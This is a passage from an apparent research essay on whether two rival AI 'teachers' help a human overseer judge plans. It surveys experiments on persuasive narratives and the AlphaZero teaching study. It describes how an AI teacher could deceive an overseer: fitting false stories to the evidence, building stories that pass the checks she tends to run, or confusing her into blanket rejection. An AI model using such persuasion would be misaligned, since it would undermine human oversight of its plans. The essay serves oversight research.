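The two readings also cancel out only if the overseer weighs them together. In another version of the courtroom example, the prosecutor speaks first and the jury absorbs the argument before the defence replies. Suppose the overseer also hears the teachers one at a time. She starts out 40% confident in a plan and will approve it at 50%. Half of the evidence arrives before each lesson, and her own reading gives each half a 50% fit. The proposing teacher can double her confidence to 80%. The opposing teacher can then double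 her remaining doubt from 20% to 40%, which leaves her 60% confident, so she approves. If she had heard both at once, she would have stayed at 40% and rejected the plan.

### The handicap of teaching the truth

Suppose the trials follow one constant rate, and an honest teacher tells the overseer so. That reading has a fit of 1/60. If the overseer will consider any reading, a dishonest rival just has to match that fit, and can do so by claiming that the record comes only from the most reliable sixtieth of controllers. The overseer then believes the next trial has a 99% chance of success, when the right answer is 57%.

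Suppose the honest teacher wants her to reach the right belief but doesn't mind how. A controller that works 60% of the time has about a 3.5% chance of producing this exact record, the highest chance of any controller. The teacher could tell her that this chance is 100% and multiply the chances for all the other controllers by the same factor of about 29. The ratios between controllers stay the same, so she still arrives at 57%. But the fit rises to about 48%, which the rival now has to match. Its best option is to claim that the record comes from a controller in the top 48%, which brings her to 76%.

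Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who feel bound to give accurate explanations are at a serious disadvantage, especially when the accurate explanation involves a lot of chance. Their example is a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention that some of the variation in temperature is probably noise.

This gives an honest AI teacher a hard choice, because the false lesson protects the overseer better on this plan. The protection is only partial, since 76% is still 19 points too high. The lesson also leaves her believing that a 60% reliable controller always fails twice and then succeeds three times, so she may badly misread the next record. A developer who rewarded teachers only for the accuracy of the overseer's belief about the current plan could end up training them to teach this way. Testing her on other plans would be more likely to reveal the false belief.

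An honest teacher might do better to explain why fit alone is a poor way to choose a reading. The theory doesn't include this option. Five tosses of a fair coin produce any particular sequence only about 3% of the time, so a low fit is normal when chance is involved. An overseer who understood that would be less impressed by a reading that made the evidence look inevitable.

### Three learners and a third concept

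The entrepreneur example has no equivalent of "change of conditions", but the fit formula still applies to that reading. Suppose the opposing teacher accepts that something changed after the second trial and adds that conditions will change again in live operation. This reading treats the five trials as the calibration reading does, so it has the same fit of 8.3%. It predicts only 50% for live operation, because it implies that the trials are no evidence about how live operation will go.

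The effect on the overseer depends on how she combines the readings. She could be one of three kinds of learner, each of whom starts by giving equal weight to every reading she has heard. The first adopts the reading that best fits the evidence. The second, a Bayesian averager, weights each reading's prediction by how well that reading fits. The third ignores fit and takes a simple average of the predictions.

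| Learner | Constant rate and calibration | With "change of conditions" added |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the best fit | 80% | Tied between 80% and 50% |
| Averages by fit | 76% | 64% |
| Ignores fit | 69% | 62% |

The averager gives the constant rate a relative weight of 1 and calibration a weight of 5. When she learns "change of conditions", she gives it a weight of 5 too, and her prediction falls from (57 + 5 × 80)/6, about 76%, to (57 + 5 × 80 + 5 × 50)/11, about 64%. If she needs 70% confidence to approve the plan, she would approve it before this lesson but not after.

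The opposing teacher's lesson lowers the estimate whichever reading is right, but whether that is an improvement depends on the reading. If the constant rate is right and the true figure is 57%, the lesson cuts the averager's error from 19 points to 7 and also brings the learner who ignores fit closer to the truth. If calibration is right and the true figure is 80%, the averager's error grows from 4 points to 16, and the best-fit learner may drop from the correct 80% to 50%.

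The overseer can't tell which case she is in by studying the record more closely. In this version, "calibration period" and "change of conditions" fit it equally well because they disagree only about what happens next. A best-fit learner has to choose between them some other way, perhaps by going with the teacher she heard last or the one she likes more, which seems a bad basis for a decision about a water supply.

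The opposing teacher gains influence by agreeing with its rival about the first two trials. If it had said that the rate was the same in all five trials and would differ only in live operation, its reading would have fitted at 1.7%. The best-fit learner would have stayed at 80%, and the averager would have moved only to 72%. A teacher competing on fit therefore has a reason to accept whatever its rival has explained well, whether or not it is true, and to disagree about something the record doesn't cover.

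Giving every concept equal weight also rewards a teacher for splitting one idea into several. Suppose the opposing teacher presents hotter weather, higher demand and older pipes as three separate concepts, each with a fit of 8.3% and a prediction of 50%. The averager's estimate falls to 57%, although she has learned nothing new about the trials from the two extra lessons. She could avoid this by giving the three concepts a single share of weight between them, but having just learned them, she might not notice that they belong together.

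### Overseers who know what the teacher wants

Real overseers could discount a reading because it suits the persuader, and could consider that the persuader chose it after seeing the data, but the receivers in the basic theory are naive and do neither.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam model distrust by having the receiver reduce the fit of any self-serving reading by a fixed percentage. The calibration reading fits five times as well as the constant rate, so the overseer would return to the constant rate only if she reduced the calibration reading's fit by more than 80%. That much distrust would also make her reject the calibration reading when it was true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam make the general point that very sceptical receivers accept self-serving readings only if those readings leave them close to their prior beliefs, so they reject accurate readings that should have changed their minds.

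It seems more useful for her to correct for the teacher's freedom to choose the break. If she had no reason to expect a break after the second trial, she should average the fit over all four places where it could fall. The average is 3.8%, so the evidence for a break is only 2.3 times as strong as the evidence for a constant rate, not five times. If she weights the predictions by fit, her own prediction falls from 76% to 70%. But if a work order shows that the engineers fixed the length of the calibration period before the first trial, the teacher could not choose the break, and the factor of five stands.

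Averaging the readings instead of choosing one doesn't reliably protect her either. It helps when her original reading fits the data badly, because she still gives it some weight. But when her original reading fits very well, averaging makes her easier to persuade. Suppose she is 20% confident in a plan and already has a reading that explains the data almost perfectly. A persuader can hardly move her if she chooses the reading that fits best, but can raise her confidence to about 33% if she averages.

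An AI teacher might also tailor its lessons to each overseer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe two investors who interpret past returns differently. One thinks 20% of funds are good, and the other thinks 40% are. A broker can persuade both by speaking to each privately, but no single public message can persuade them both. An interpretation modest enough to convince the optimist leaves the pessimist thinking there is only a 38% chance that the fund is good. Requiring both AI teachers to give the same lessons to several overseers with different backgrounds would use this limit as a safeguard, though the overseers would lose some of the benefit of individual teaching.

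Making teachers commit to their lessons before the results arrive offers only limited protection. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who doesn't know what the data will show but can supply several readings in advance. Before an election, for example, a politician can say both that the voting system is fair and that his opponents have rigged it. Supporters who expect him to win will find the first story more plausible if officials declare him the winner and the second if they don't, so either result makes them more confident that he is the rightful winner.

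A proposing teacher could do the same before a sixth water trial by teaching that hot weather is the best test of a controller and also that sensors often go wrong in the heat. The overseer would remember the first lesson if the trial succeeded and the second if it failed. Aina shows that when there are only two possible states and two possible results, a persuader can lead a receiver who initially gives each state a 50% chance to any belief it likes after either result.

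No single reading would allow that. If the overseer uses one reading consistently, the estimates she might hold after the trial, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must average to her present estimate. One way to check this is to have her write down in advance what she would conclude from a success and from a failure. If both answers are higher than her present estimate, or both are lower, her lessons have taught her to reason inconsistently.

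### More trials

New data can settle a disagreement between readings only if the teachers can't reinterpret it too. Suppose the engineers run ten more trials under peak summer demand, and both teachers agree beforehand that the controller's success rate in those trials will match its success rate in live operation. These are the predictions after good results and after bad ones.

| Reading | After five trials | 8 successes in 10 more | 2 successes in 10 more |
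|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 57% | 71% | 35% |
| Calibration period | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Change of conditions | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The readings began 30 points apart and are now 9 or 15 points apart. An overseer who needs 70% confidence would reach the same verdict under all three, so she no longer has to decide which teacher was right about April.

Without that agreement, more data can make beliefs more biased. This happened in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's simulations of a single persuader, because a longer record gave the persuader more places to put a convenient break. They also prove that a persuader can't lead the receiver to a particular false belief once the receiver has enough data with only one possible interpretation. With enough ambiguous data, though, the persuader can lead the receiver to any belief that the clear data hasn't ruled out.

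Schwartzstein and Sunderam also examined a real case, the business book *Good to Great*. Its author, Jim Collins, picked 11 companies that each had 15 years of exceptional stock returns and argued that they had changed at the start of that period. On the data he used, a reading with a change at that point fitted eight times as well as one with a constant average return. After nearly 20 more years of returns, it fitted 25% worse. The book was still among the best-selling business titles 15 years after publication, so the new data doesn't seem to have hurt its popularity much.

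### Choosing a trial that is hard to explain away

When an honest person designs the next trial, the most informative design isn't always the best. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) analyses a contest between an honest sender, who designs an experiment and truthfully reports how it works, and a biased narrator, who offers a rival account of the result. The receiver believes whichever account fits the result better.

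In Jain's main example, a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a policy is good and will support it at 50%. A politician always wants her support. Suppose a researcher runs a perfect experiment, which gives encouraging evidence if the policy is good and discouraging evidence if it is bad. The evidence turns out to be discouraging. The voter had given that result a 60% chance, so the researcher's account has a fit of 60%. The politician then claims that good policies always produce discouraging evidence and that bad ones produce it two-thirds of the time. His account has a fit of 80% and raises her estimate to 50%, so she supports a policy that the experiment has shown to be bad. She would have been better off with no evidence, because she would have opposed the policy.

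The researcher's best experiment is less informative. It always gives discouraging evidence when the policy is bad, but also does so half the time when the policy is good. Discouraging evidence now has a fit of 80% under the true account too, so the two accounts tie, and Jain assumes that the voter then sides with the researcher. The voter opposes the policy when the evidence is discouraging and supports it when the evidence is encouraging. She therefore never supports a bad policy, but she also opposes half of the good ones.

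For the water network, this would mean a trial so demanding that many sound schemes fail it. Failure would then be unsurprising, so the proposing teacher would have less room to explain it away. The city would have to decide whether this was worth losing sound schemes for. If the overseer, unlike Jain's voter, could see when the proposing teacher was making things up, the city would not need to lose any.

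Jain also finds that when the narrator's interests are completely opposed to the receiver's, the sender can do no better than to provide no information, and that the narrator gains power if the receiver trusts the sender less. The model has only one narrator, so we can't tell from it what an opposing teacher would do. A teacher that wants rejections would presumably try to explain away the successes, and a trial designed to make failures convincing would make the successes easier to explain away.

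### Arguments about causes

Even unlimited data doesn't remove the problem if the teachers can choose which variables the overseer looks at. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) assume that the receiver sees how the disclosed variables are statistically related, with no sampling error. The persuader chooses which variables to disclose and proposes a causal story that must be consistent with the data on them. A naive receiver accepts any consistent story, so a persuader can convince her that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated. A sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only when the data rules out every rival story about the variables she knows.

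Even the sophisticated receiver can go wrong. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume, for the sake of argument, that an MBA has no effect on earnings. Able people with good social skills tend both to get the degree and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to think that the degree raises pay, so it also tells her about job experience. She can see that experience and MBAs are unrelated in general, but related among people who earn the same amount. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experience would be related to MBAs in general, because it raises earnings. The only causal explanation that fits these three variables is that experience and the degree both raise pay. She therefore reaches a false conclusion, even though the school told her nothing false about the data and she reasoned correctly from what she was shown.

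Her employer tries to correct her by pointing out that ability affects both degrees and pay. She checks and finds that among equally able people, those with MBAs still earn more. The difference comes from social skills, which nobody has mentioned, but she attributes it to the degree. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that, in general, one or two well-chosen variables are often enough to convince someone of a causal link, but dispelling that belief requires disclosing all the common causes. However, nobody can persuade a sophisticated receiver that a causal link runs opposite to its true direction.

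This asymmetry puts an opposing teacher at a disadvantage whenever the plan depends on a false causal claim. Suppose districts that use the new pumping scheme have fewer burst mains, but only because they also have newer pipes and larger repair crews. If the opposing teacher explains only the pipes, the overseer will compare districts with pipes of the same age, still find fewer bursts where the scheme is in use, and reasonably conclude that it works. The teacher must also explain the crews and anything else that affects both where the scheme is used and how often mains burst, so an honest opponent may need a much longer curriculum than a misleading proponent.

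An experiment could make those lessons unnecessary. If engineers switched the scheme on and off at random over many weeks, the districts' pipes and repair crews would be the same in both conditions, and any other cause that neither teacher had mentioned would be the same on average.

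## How people choose between rival interpretations in experiments

An overseer who hears two interpretations of the water trials might adopt the one that fits the data better, average the two with more weight on the better fit, or ignore fit and weight them equally. Economists have begun to measure which of these people do by showing them rival interpretations of the same evidence and paying them according to how well they judge. None of the experiments used AI teachers, so they are only analogues of rival teaching.

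In experiments, people mostly handled rival interpretations badly when they couldn't check them, but did surprisingly well when they could.

### Two robots and one ball

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave 300 Americans an online version of a classic task. Two bags, A and B, each hold six balls that are purple or orange. A computer picks a bag at random and draws one ball from it, and the participant says how likely the bag is to be A. In this version, two "robots" have each proposed a way to fill the bags, and a coin toss that the participant doesn't see has decided which proposal the computer followed.

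Each robot's proposal is an interpretation of the evidence, because it determines what a purple ball implies about the bag. Participants saw both proposals and the correct answer under each, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each robot.

In one of the tasks, the first robot puts one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B. The second robot puts five in A and one in B. These are the chances that the bag is A, calculated from those numbers:

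| | After a purple ball | After an orange ball |
|---|---|---|
| First robot's reading | 25% | 63% |
| Second robot's reading | 83% | 17% |
| Adopting the better fit | 83% | 63% |
| Averaging by fit (correct) | 60% | 43% |
| Ignoring fit | 54% | 40% |

The second robot's reading fits a purple ball better because its bags hold six purple balls in total, while the first robot's hold only four. The first robot's reading fits an orange ball better because its bags hold eight orange balls to the second robot's six.

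Each participant did seven tasks like this one. About 33% of the answers were within two percentage points of the better-fitting robot's answer, 18% were that close to the answer people would get by ignoring fit, and 8% were that close to the correct average. Another 12% matched the worse-fitting robot's answer, which Aina and Schneider attribute mostly to people misjudging which robot fitted better. Many participants were consistent across tasks, and 30% relied on a single robot's answer in all seven.

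In these tasks the better reading fitted 1.3 to 3 times as well as the worse one, so it never deserved all the weight. The mix of habits was also much the same across pairs of robots. The calibration reading fits the water trials five times as well as the constant rate does, and a proposing teacher could probably persuade some overseers completely with a much smaller lead.

The average answer was only about five points from the correct one, but hardly anyone gave an answer near the average. Individual errors cancelled out across the group, so the average made people seem better at weighing rival interpretations than they were. In a city with one overseer, there are no other judgments to cancel that overseer's error.

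### Evidence that can't change the verdict

Bag A can represent a sound plan, bag B a flawed one, and a purple ball a good trial result. The overseer approves a plan if she thinks it is more likely sound than flawed. In the task above, an overseer who averages by fit approves after a purple ball and rejects after an orange one. She approves 50% of sound plans and 33% of flawed ones. This gives a modest d' of 0.43, but one ball provides only modest evidence. An overseer who ignores fit makes the same decisions.

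The overseer who adopts the interpretation that fits better approves every plan. If someone swapped the labels on the bags, she would reject every plan, which is blanket doubt. In both cases, the engineers' trial has no effect on her decision.

Real participants often became more confident of the same bag whichever colour came out. Some met the same pair of robots twice and saw a different colour each time, which gave Aina and Schneider 300 pairs of answers to compare. In half of those pairs, both answers were above 50% or both were below it. Aina's earlier theory predicted this effect for a persuader who supplies contradictory stories in advance, but here two conflicting interpretations produced it even though the robots weren't persuading anyone. Rival teachers will often supply such conflicting interpretations too.

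A follow-up experiment suggests a remedy. In one condition, both robots agreed about which bag a purple ball pointed to and disagreed only about how strongly. In that condition, fewer than 10% of the pairs moved the same way regardless of colour, compared with 55% in a group that saw conflicting robots. So it seems worth getting both teachers to agree, before the engineers run a sixth water trial, that a success would count for the plan and a failure against it. The opposing teacher could still say that a success on a mild night counts for very little.

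Another condition in that follow-up added a third robot, somewhat like a neutral third teacher. In one of the two tasks, its reading was an exact blend of the other two robots' readings, so its answer was the correct average. Only about 10% of answers across both tasks matched the third robot's, while 28% matched the best-fitting robot's. A blend of two readings can never fit better than the better of the two, so anyone who chooses by fit will not choose the blend. An overseer might therefore rarely accept a sensible compromise from a neutral teacher.

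Two other changes made little difference. People still chose by fit about as often when the instructions didn't mention that the robots were equally likely to be right, which is closer to the position of an overseer with two unfamiliar teachers. And when people had to click a button five times to see each robot's answer, they revealed both in 84% of tasks. That is mildly encouraging, since it means most people want to hear both sides when doing so takes little effort, but a course of lessons takes much more.

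People may also respond less to evidence overall when they have two interpretations of it. On a scale where 1 means that people respond as strongly as they should, participants scored 0.82 with one robot and 0.69 with two. Aina and Schneider report this only for comparison with older work, because the scale suits people who use a single interpretation.

Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, relied less on a single robot. People who consistently weighed the readings properly had a median response time more than three times that of people who picked one reading. Aina and Schneider also cite Musolff and Zimmermann, who found that people rely more on one reading when the calculation is harder. The calculation will presumably be harder for a plan that needs an AI to explain it than for the two bags of balls in the experiment.

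### Readings that people can check

A single ball can't show that either robot is wrong. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) instead studied people who had enough data to detect a false interpretation if they knew where to look.

The 414 subjects came to a laboratory at the University of Zurich. In each round, a subject chose how much to invest by following one of two advisers. The advisers had different causal stories about how the investment, the payoff and two coloured counters affected one another. One might claim, for example, that the investment raises the red counter, which raises the blue counter, which raises the payoff. In the 14 main rounds, one adviser had the correct story and the other had the same story with the counters swapped.

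Subjects could open as many as 18 charts, each showing whether two of these quantities rose and fell together, usually with a third held fixed. Nobody told them how to use a chart to test a story.

In the water network, suppose the proposing teacher claims that the pumping scheme prevents bursts only by smoothing out pressure peaks. If that is right, districts with equally smooth pressure should have the same number of bursts whether or not they use the scheme. If those with the scheme have fewer, the teacher's explanation is wrong or incomplete. An overseer can notice this without calculating how many bursts the scheme prevents.

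The average subject chose the correct adviser in 10 of the 14 rounds, where guessing would average 7. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of subjects could use the charts to reject any false story, although they still made mistakes in about one round in ten. Another 24% caught only some kinds of error. Many of them could spot when two quantities weren't related as a story claimed, but not when the check required holding a third quantity fixed. The remaining 17.5% made no consistent use of the data.

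Subjects mostly seemed to know what to look for. The median subject opened four of the 18 charts in a round, and usually chose charts on which the two stories differed. They seldom looked at the chart relating investment to payoff, which would have let them estimate the best investment directly.

Tripling the stakes didn't help. In one part of their paper, Ambuehl and Thysen blame the remaining failures on limited motivation, and in another they blame limited ability. Ability seems the better explanation, because more money should have helped people who just weren't trying.

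### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ mainly in what the evidence could rule out. Either robot could have produced the ball, so participants could only weigh how likely each interpretation was, which takes arithmetic. In Zurich, a false story directly contradicted the charts, and people seem to spot contradictions more naturally than they work out probabilities.

People may have used the same habit in both experiments, which is to choose the story that best fits the data. This works well when the data is plentiful and free of noise, because only the true story will match all of it. It works badly with one ball, which can favour the wrong robot by luck. In four extra rounds in Zurich, both advisers were wrong. In three of these, one adviser's story contradicted the data in fewer ways than the other's, and roughly 60 to 70% of subjects chose it, which looks a lot like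 choosing by fit.

The subjects also differed. The Zurich group had to stay for at least 75 minutes, earned about $60 on average, and included many science and engineering students. When Ambuehl and Thysen piloted their experiment online, more than 80% of participants didn't open a single chart. Aina and Schneider also recruited online, but their participants had nothing to look up. Being able to check an interpretation helps only if the overseer does it, and an overseer who approves plans every day might behave more like the online group than the Zurich group.

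The five water trials are more like the ball than the charts, since they can't rule out either "calibration period" or "change of conditions". The opposing teacher would probably help the overseer more by teaching a concept that has consequences outside these trials and telling her where to look for them. For example, if early failures are harmless, controllers in other cities that failed early should have done well afterwards.

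There are a few reasons to expect worse results than in Zurich when the teachers are AIs. The false stories were wrong because two counters had changed places, and nobody had designed them to deceive. An AI that knew which four charts an overseer tends to open could build a false story that agreed with those four. The Zurich charts also showed the true relationships without sampling error, while a city has only a few years of patchy records.

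Ambuehl and Thysen also left out pairs of stories that imply the same correlations and differ only in what would happen if someone intervened. People can't use a chart to tell which story in such a pair is right. The overseer has much the same difficulty choosing between "calibration period" and "change of conditions".

In an earlier version of the Zurich experiment, about a third of subjects sometimes chose a story for how simple or complicated it was, and more of them preferred complicated stories than simple ones. A teacher could exploit this weakness too.

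### When people can't tell who is right

Some of the Zurich subjects couldn't identify the correct adviser, or didn't try. About 18% of all subjects chose the option with the better worst case, and about the same share seemed to choose at random. Only 4% chose the adviser who promised the most.

When an overseer can't decide between the teachers, assuming the worst case would usually favour the opposing one. If approving a flawed plan could crack a water main and rejecting a sound one only wastes money, a cautious overseer who is undecided will reject the plan, whether it is sound or flawed. An opposing teacher rewarded for rejections might then succeed just by confusing her.

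In a second part of the experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen took away the charts and the stories, so subjects could see only what the advisers promised. In the main version, the payoffs in Swiss francs were roughly these:

| | If adviser 1 is right | If adviser 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow adviser 1 | 72 | 18 |
| Follow adviser 2 | 42 | 48 |

Following adviser 2 is the cautious choice, because it pays at least 42. But an adviser naturally describes the world as he believes it to be, so he reports the payoffs in only one column. Adviser 1 says that following him pays 72 and following his rival pays 42. Adviser 2 says that following him pays 48 and following his rival pays 18. Adviser 1 looks like the obvious choice because both of his numbers are higher, and only adviser 2's forecast shows that following adviser 1 could pay just 18.

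About a third of subjects followed the adviser who promised the most when they saw the payoffs by column, but fewer than a tenth did when they saw them by row. To find out which format caused mistakes, Ambuehl and Thysen changed the payoffs so that one choice was better whichever adviser was right. Subjects almost always found it when they read by row, but about a quarter missed it when they read by column.

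This seems directly relevant to AI teachers, since each would naturally explain what approval and rejection lead to if its own reading is correct. The overseer then has to combine half of each teacher's account with half of the other's. The city could do that for her by printing a table with one row for approval and one for rejection. The table would cost almost nothing, and it's one of the few safeguards here that an experiment directly supports.

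### Advisers who fit their stories to the facts

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) included people who chose an interpretation to influence someone else, which nobody did in the experiments with robots or causal stories. Their participants played advisers and investors, and both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. The investor knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time, but not when, and had to estimate the chance of success under the current one.

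The adviser sent the investor a narrative made up of three numbers: the year of the change, the success rate before it and the success rate after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind of adviser he had.

In an example from the paper, the actual change came in year 6, when the success rate fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate can claim instead that the change came in year 3 and that the rate rose from 33% to 72%. The investor cares only about the rate after the change, but moving the date helps make the 72% believable. A proposing teacher who places the end of the calibration period just after the second failed trial does the same thing.

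The narratives swayed investors, who ended up more optimistic with an optimistic adviser than with a pessimistic one, even when they knew the adviser had no extra information. Narratives that fitted the record better were more persuasive, including when Barron and Fries varied the fit themselves. Advisers seemed to expect this, because they adjusted the date and the earlier success rate in their narratives to fit the record.

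The most worrying result for rival teaching comes from investors who were shown two narratives, one describing the true process that had generated the record and one from a human adviser. When asked which was closer to the truth, they picked the adviser's 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

If a proposing teacher offered a tailored reading and an opposing teacher simply taught the truth, the overseer would, on this evidence, have about an even chance of siding with the right one. These advisers were ordinary people choosing three numbers, whereas an AI could instantly try every date and success rate and choose among far more kinds of story.

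Competition did have one good effect in the same treatment. Advisers saw a rival narrative before writing their own, and Barron and Fries varied how well the rival fitted the record. When it fitted better, advisers' own narratives also fitted better and made less biased claims about the company. They had to stay close to the record because an exaggerated claim usually fits it worse, and the investor would then have preferred the rival.

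An opposing teacher might help even before it teaches the overseer anything. If it first publishes a reading that fits well, the proposing teacher has less room to exaggerate. A vague or badly fitting reading would put little pressure on the proposing teacher. This restraint would apply to either teacher, so the city could have both submit drafts, read each other's, and revise before teaching begins. Overseers might still not judge plans any better, because a less biased reading that fits better could also mislead them more convincingly.

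### Warnings, disclosure and corrections

Barron and Fries found that fully disclosing the adviser's incentives to the investor did not bring the average investor closer to the truth. Neither did a nudge or, in a third treatment, giving the investor some private information. The disclosure treatment resembles telling the overseer what each teacher wants, which would be simpler than using opposing teachers.

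This is disappointing, since machine learners in an earlier simulation could learn a good deal from a hostile teacher once they had information about its motive. People may not know how to use that information. An investor who learns that his adviser wants a high estimate still has to decide how far to lower it, and he can't tell from the narrative how much the adviser exaggerated.

The same economists, Barron and Fries (2025), registered a more thorough test, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, and planned to recruit 720 people for four treatments. In one, investors would learn the adviser's incentives in every round. In another, they would also read that advisers with a conflict of interest may bias their messages, and see a warning whenever they had such an adviser. The registry lists no results, though a later version of the working paper may contain them.

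The registration helps in judging the earlier failures. The persuasion effect in the basic treatment was 4.8 percentage points, and the planned samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 2.7 points. So the experiment could reliably detect the benefit of a warning only if it removed more than half of the effect. Barron and Fries used the same sample size in most of their earlier treatments, so those might have missed a smaller benefit. Disclosure may help a little, but there is no sign that it's enough.

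Correcting a lesson afterwards may not work well. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026) reports on a study by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann in which false claims kept influencing people after the researchers had clearly disproved them, especially when the claims were part of an emotional story. An opposing teacher has a harder job, because an interpretation such as "calibration period" isn't a false claim that it can disprove. If the proposing teacher goes first and tells an emotional story about a city that lost patience with a good controller, some of the story's influence will probably survive the opposing teacher's reply.

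Part of the case for a second teacher is that one teacher alone can distort the overseer's judgment. In *Narratives, belief movements, and economic fluctuations*, Fan and Fries found that people who had seen a single well-fitting narrative held substantially more extreme beliefs than people who had seen none.

### Halfway answers

Another experiment, by Kendall and Charles, points in a different direction. As Ambuehl and Thysen describe it, people were asked to interpret a table of data on three yes-or-no variables, and some were given either one causal story about the data or two conflicting ones. People who got one story shifted their choices towards what it implied, while those who got two chose something in between.

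That would be more encouraging for rival teaching than the robots were, since a person who settles in between has let both lessons affect her. But a participant in the main sample who made the worst possible choices lost only 33 cents, and choosing the middle is an easy way to avoid thinking. The middle isn't necessarily accurate either, because if one of the stories is right, a choice in between is wrong, though less wrong than following the other story.

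The experiments also differed in the answers they allowed. Kendall and Charles let people choose a middle course, and Aina and Schneider let them state any probability. Ambuehl and Thysen made them follow one adviser or the other, because they wanted to study situations with no middle option, such as referendums. An overseer who can only approve or reject a plan has no middle option either. She may weigh both lessons and conclude that the plan is 60% likely to be good, but her verdict will be the same as that of someone who fully accepted the proposing teacher's lesson.

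The city could give the overseer a middle option, such as running the scheme in one district for the summer. If she is torn between the teachers, she could then act on her doubt without rejecting a plan that may be sound, and the trial would produce evidence about where the teachers disagree. The option would help less if she adopts whichever reading fits best, because she would be 80% sure of the scheme and see no reason to wait.

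## When a second course of teaching is more than a person can absorb

In the experiments on rival interpretations, each interpretation fit on one screen. But a lesson in a concept that a machine discovered may take hours, and an overseer with two teachers has to take two courses. There may be more concepts than she can learn, she may learn them all and find that they conflict, or the argument connecting them to the plan may be too long to check. How soon she reaches these limits depends on how much people can learn from a single AI teacher, and the best evidence about that comes from chess.

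### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They published the study again as a journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

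They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, written as a list of numbers, v. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through many possible sequences of moves and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared that sequence with worse ones from the same search. They then looked for the simplest v, meaning the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, for which

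v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is AlphaZero's internal activity t moves into the chosen sequence, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen sequence as in the worse one at every move. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because those positions were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.

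Most of the resulting concepts were no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions showing a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe them better than patterns from human games did. Fewer than 2 concepts in 100 passed both filters.

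The teaching relied on examples, without verbal explanation. The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together. In the 2023 version, they had two hours for the first set, one hour to study the answers and two hours for the final set.

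| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. By the usual formula, the standard error can't be below about 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average. The average gain is then less than three times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the published figures.

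Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because it rests on four people. They note that puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. They also note that the lesson may just have prompted players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers would have helped rule that out, but world champions are hard to recruit.

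One of the puzzles shows why such concepts are hard to put into words. The grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move leaves a small hole near Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the hole, the sacrifice loses. Schut and colleagues show another puzzle for the same concept and concede that it isn't obvious what the two have in common.

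So people can learn at least some machine concepts. But some of the best chess players in the world spent about five hours studying three or four of them and still missed more than half of the final puzzles. An official who took a course of that size from each of two teachers would need more than a full working day before she gave her verdict, and she may be less skilled at reading pressure logs than those players are at chess.

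AlphaZero also had no stake in what the grandmasters came to believe. Researchers chose the puzzles, and the grandmasters had no plan to approve. The researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which is reasonable in chess, where its wins show that its moves are good. But if an overseer were graded against the judgment of the teacher proposing the plans, the overseer could get a perfect score by learning to agree with that teacher, and would then approve all the teacher's flawed plans.

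### What later studies of teaching add

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. The program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, cites later research showing that human play improved. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the separate fights on a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, and peaked in 2016–2019. The study was observational and the rise began before AlphaGo, so AI may explain only part of it.

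Cerioli and colleagues' error data is more relevant to overload. In balanced games, professional Go players' error rates climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the rates for a mixed group of Go programs seem to stay low. They cautiously suggest that people have learned to play more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than programs do. An overseer could similarly learn to notice more features of a plan than she can weigh.

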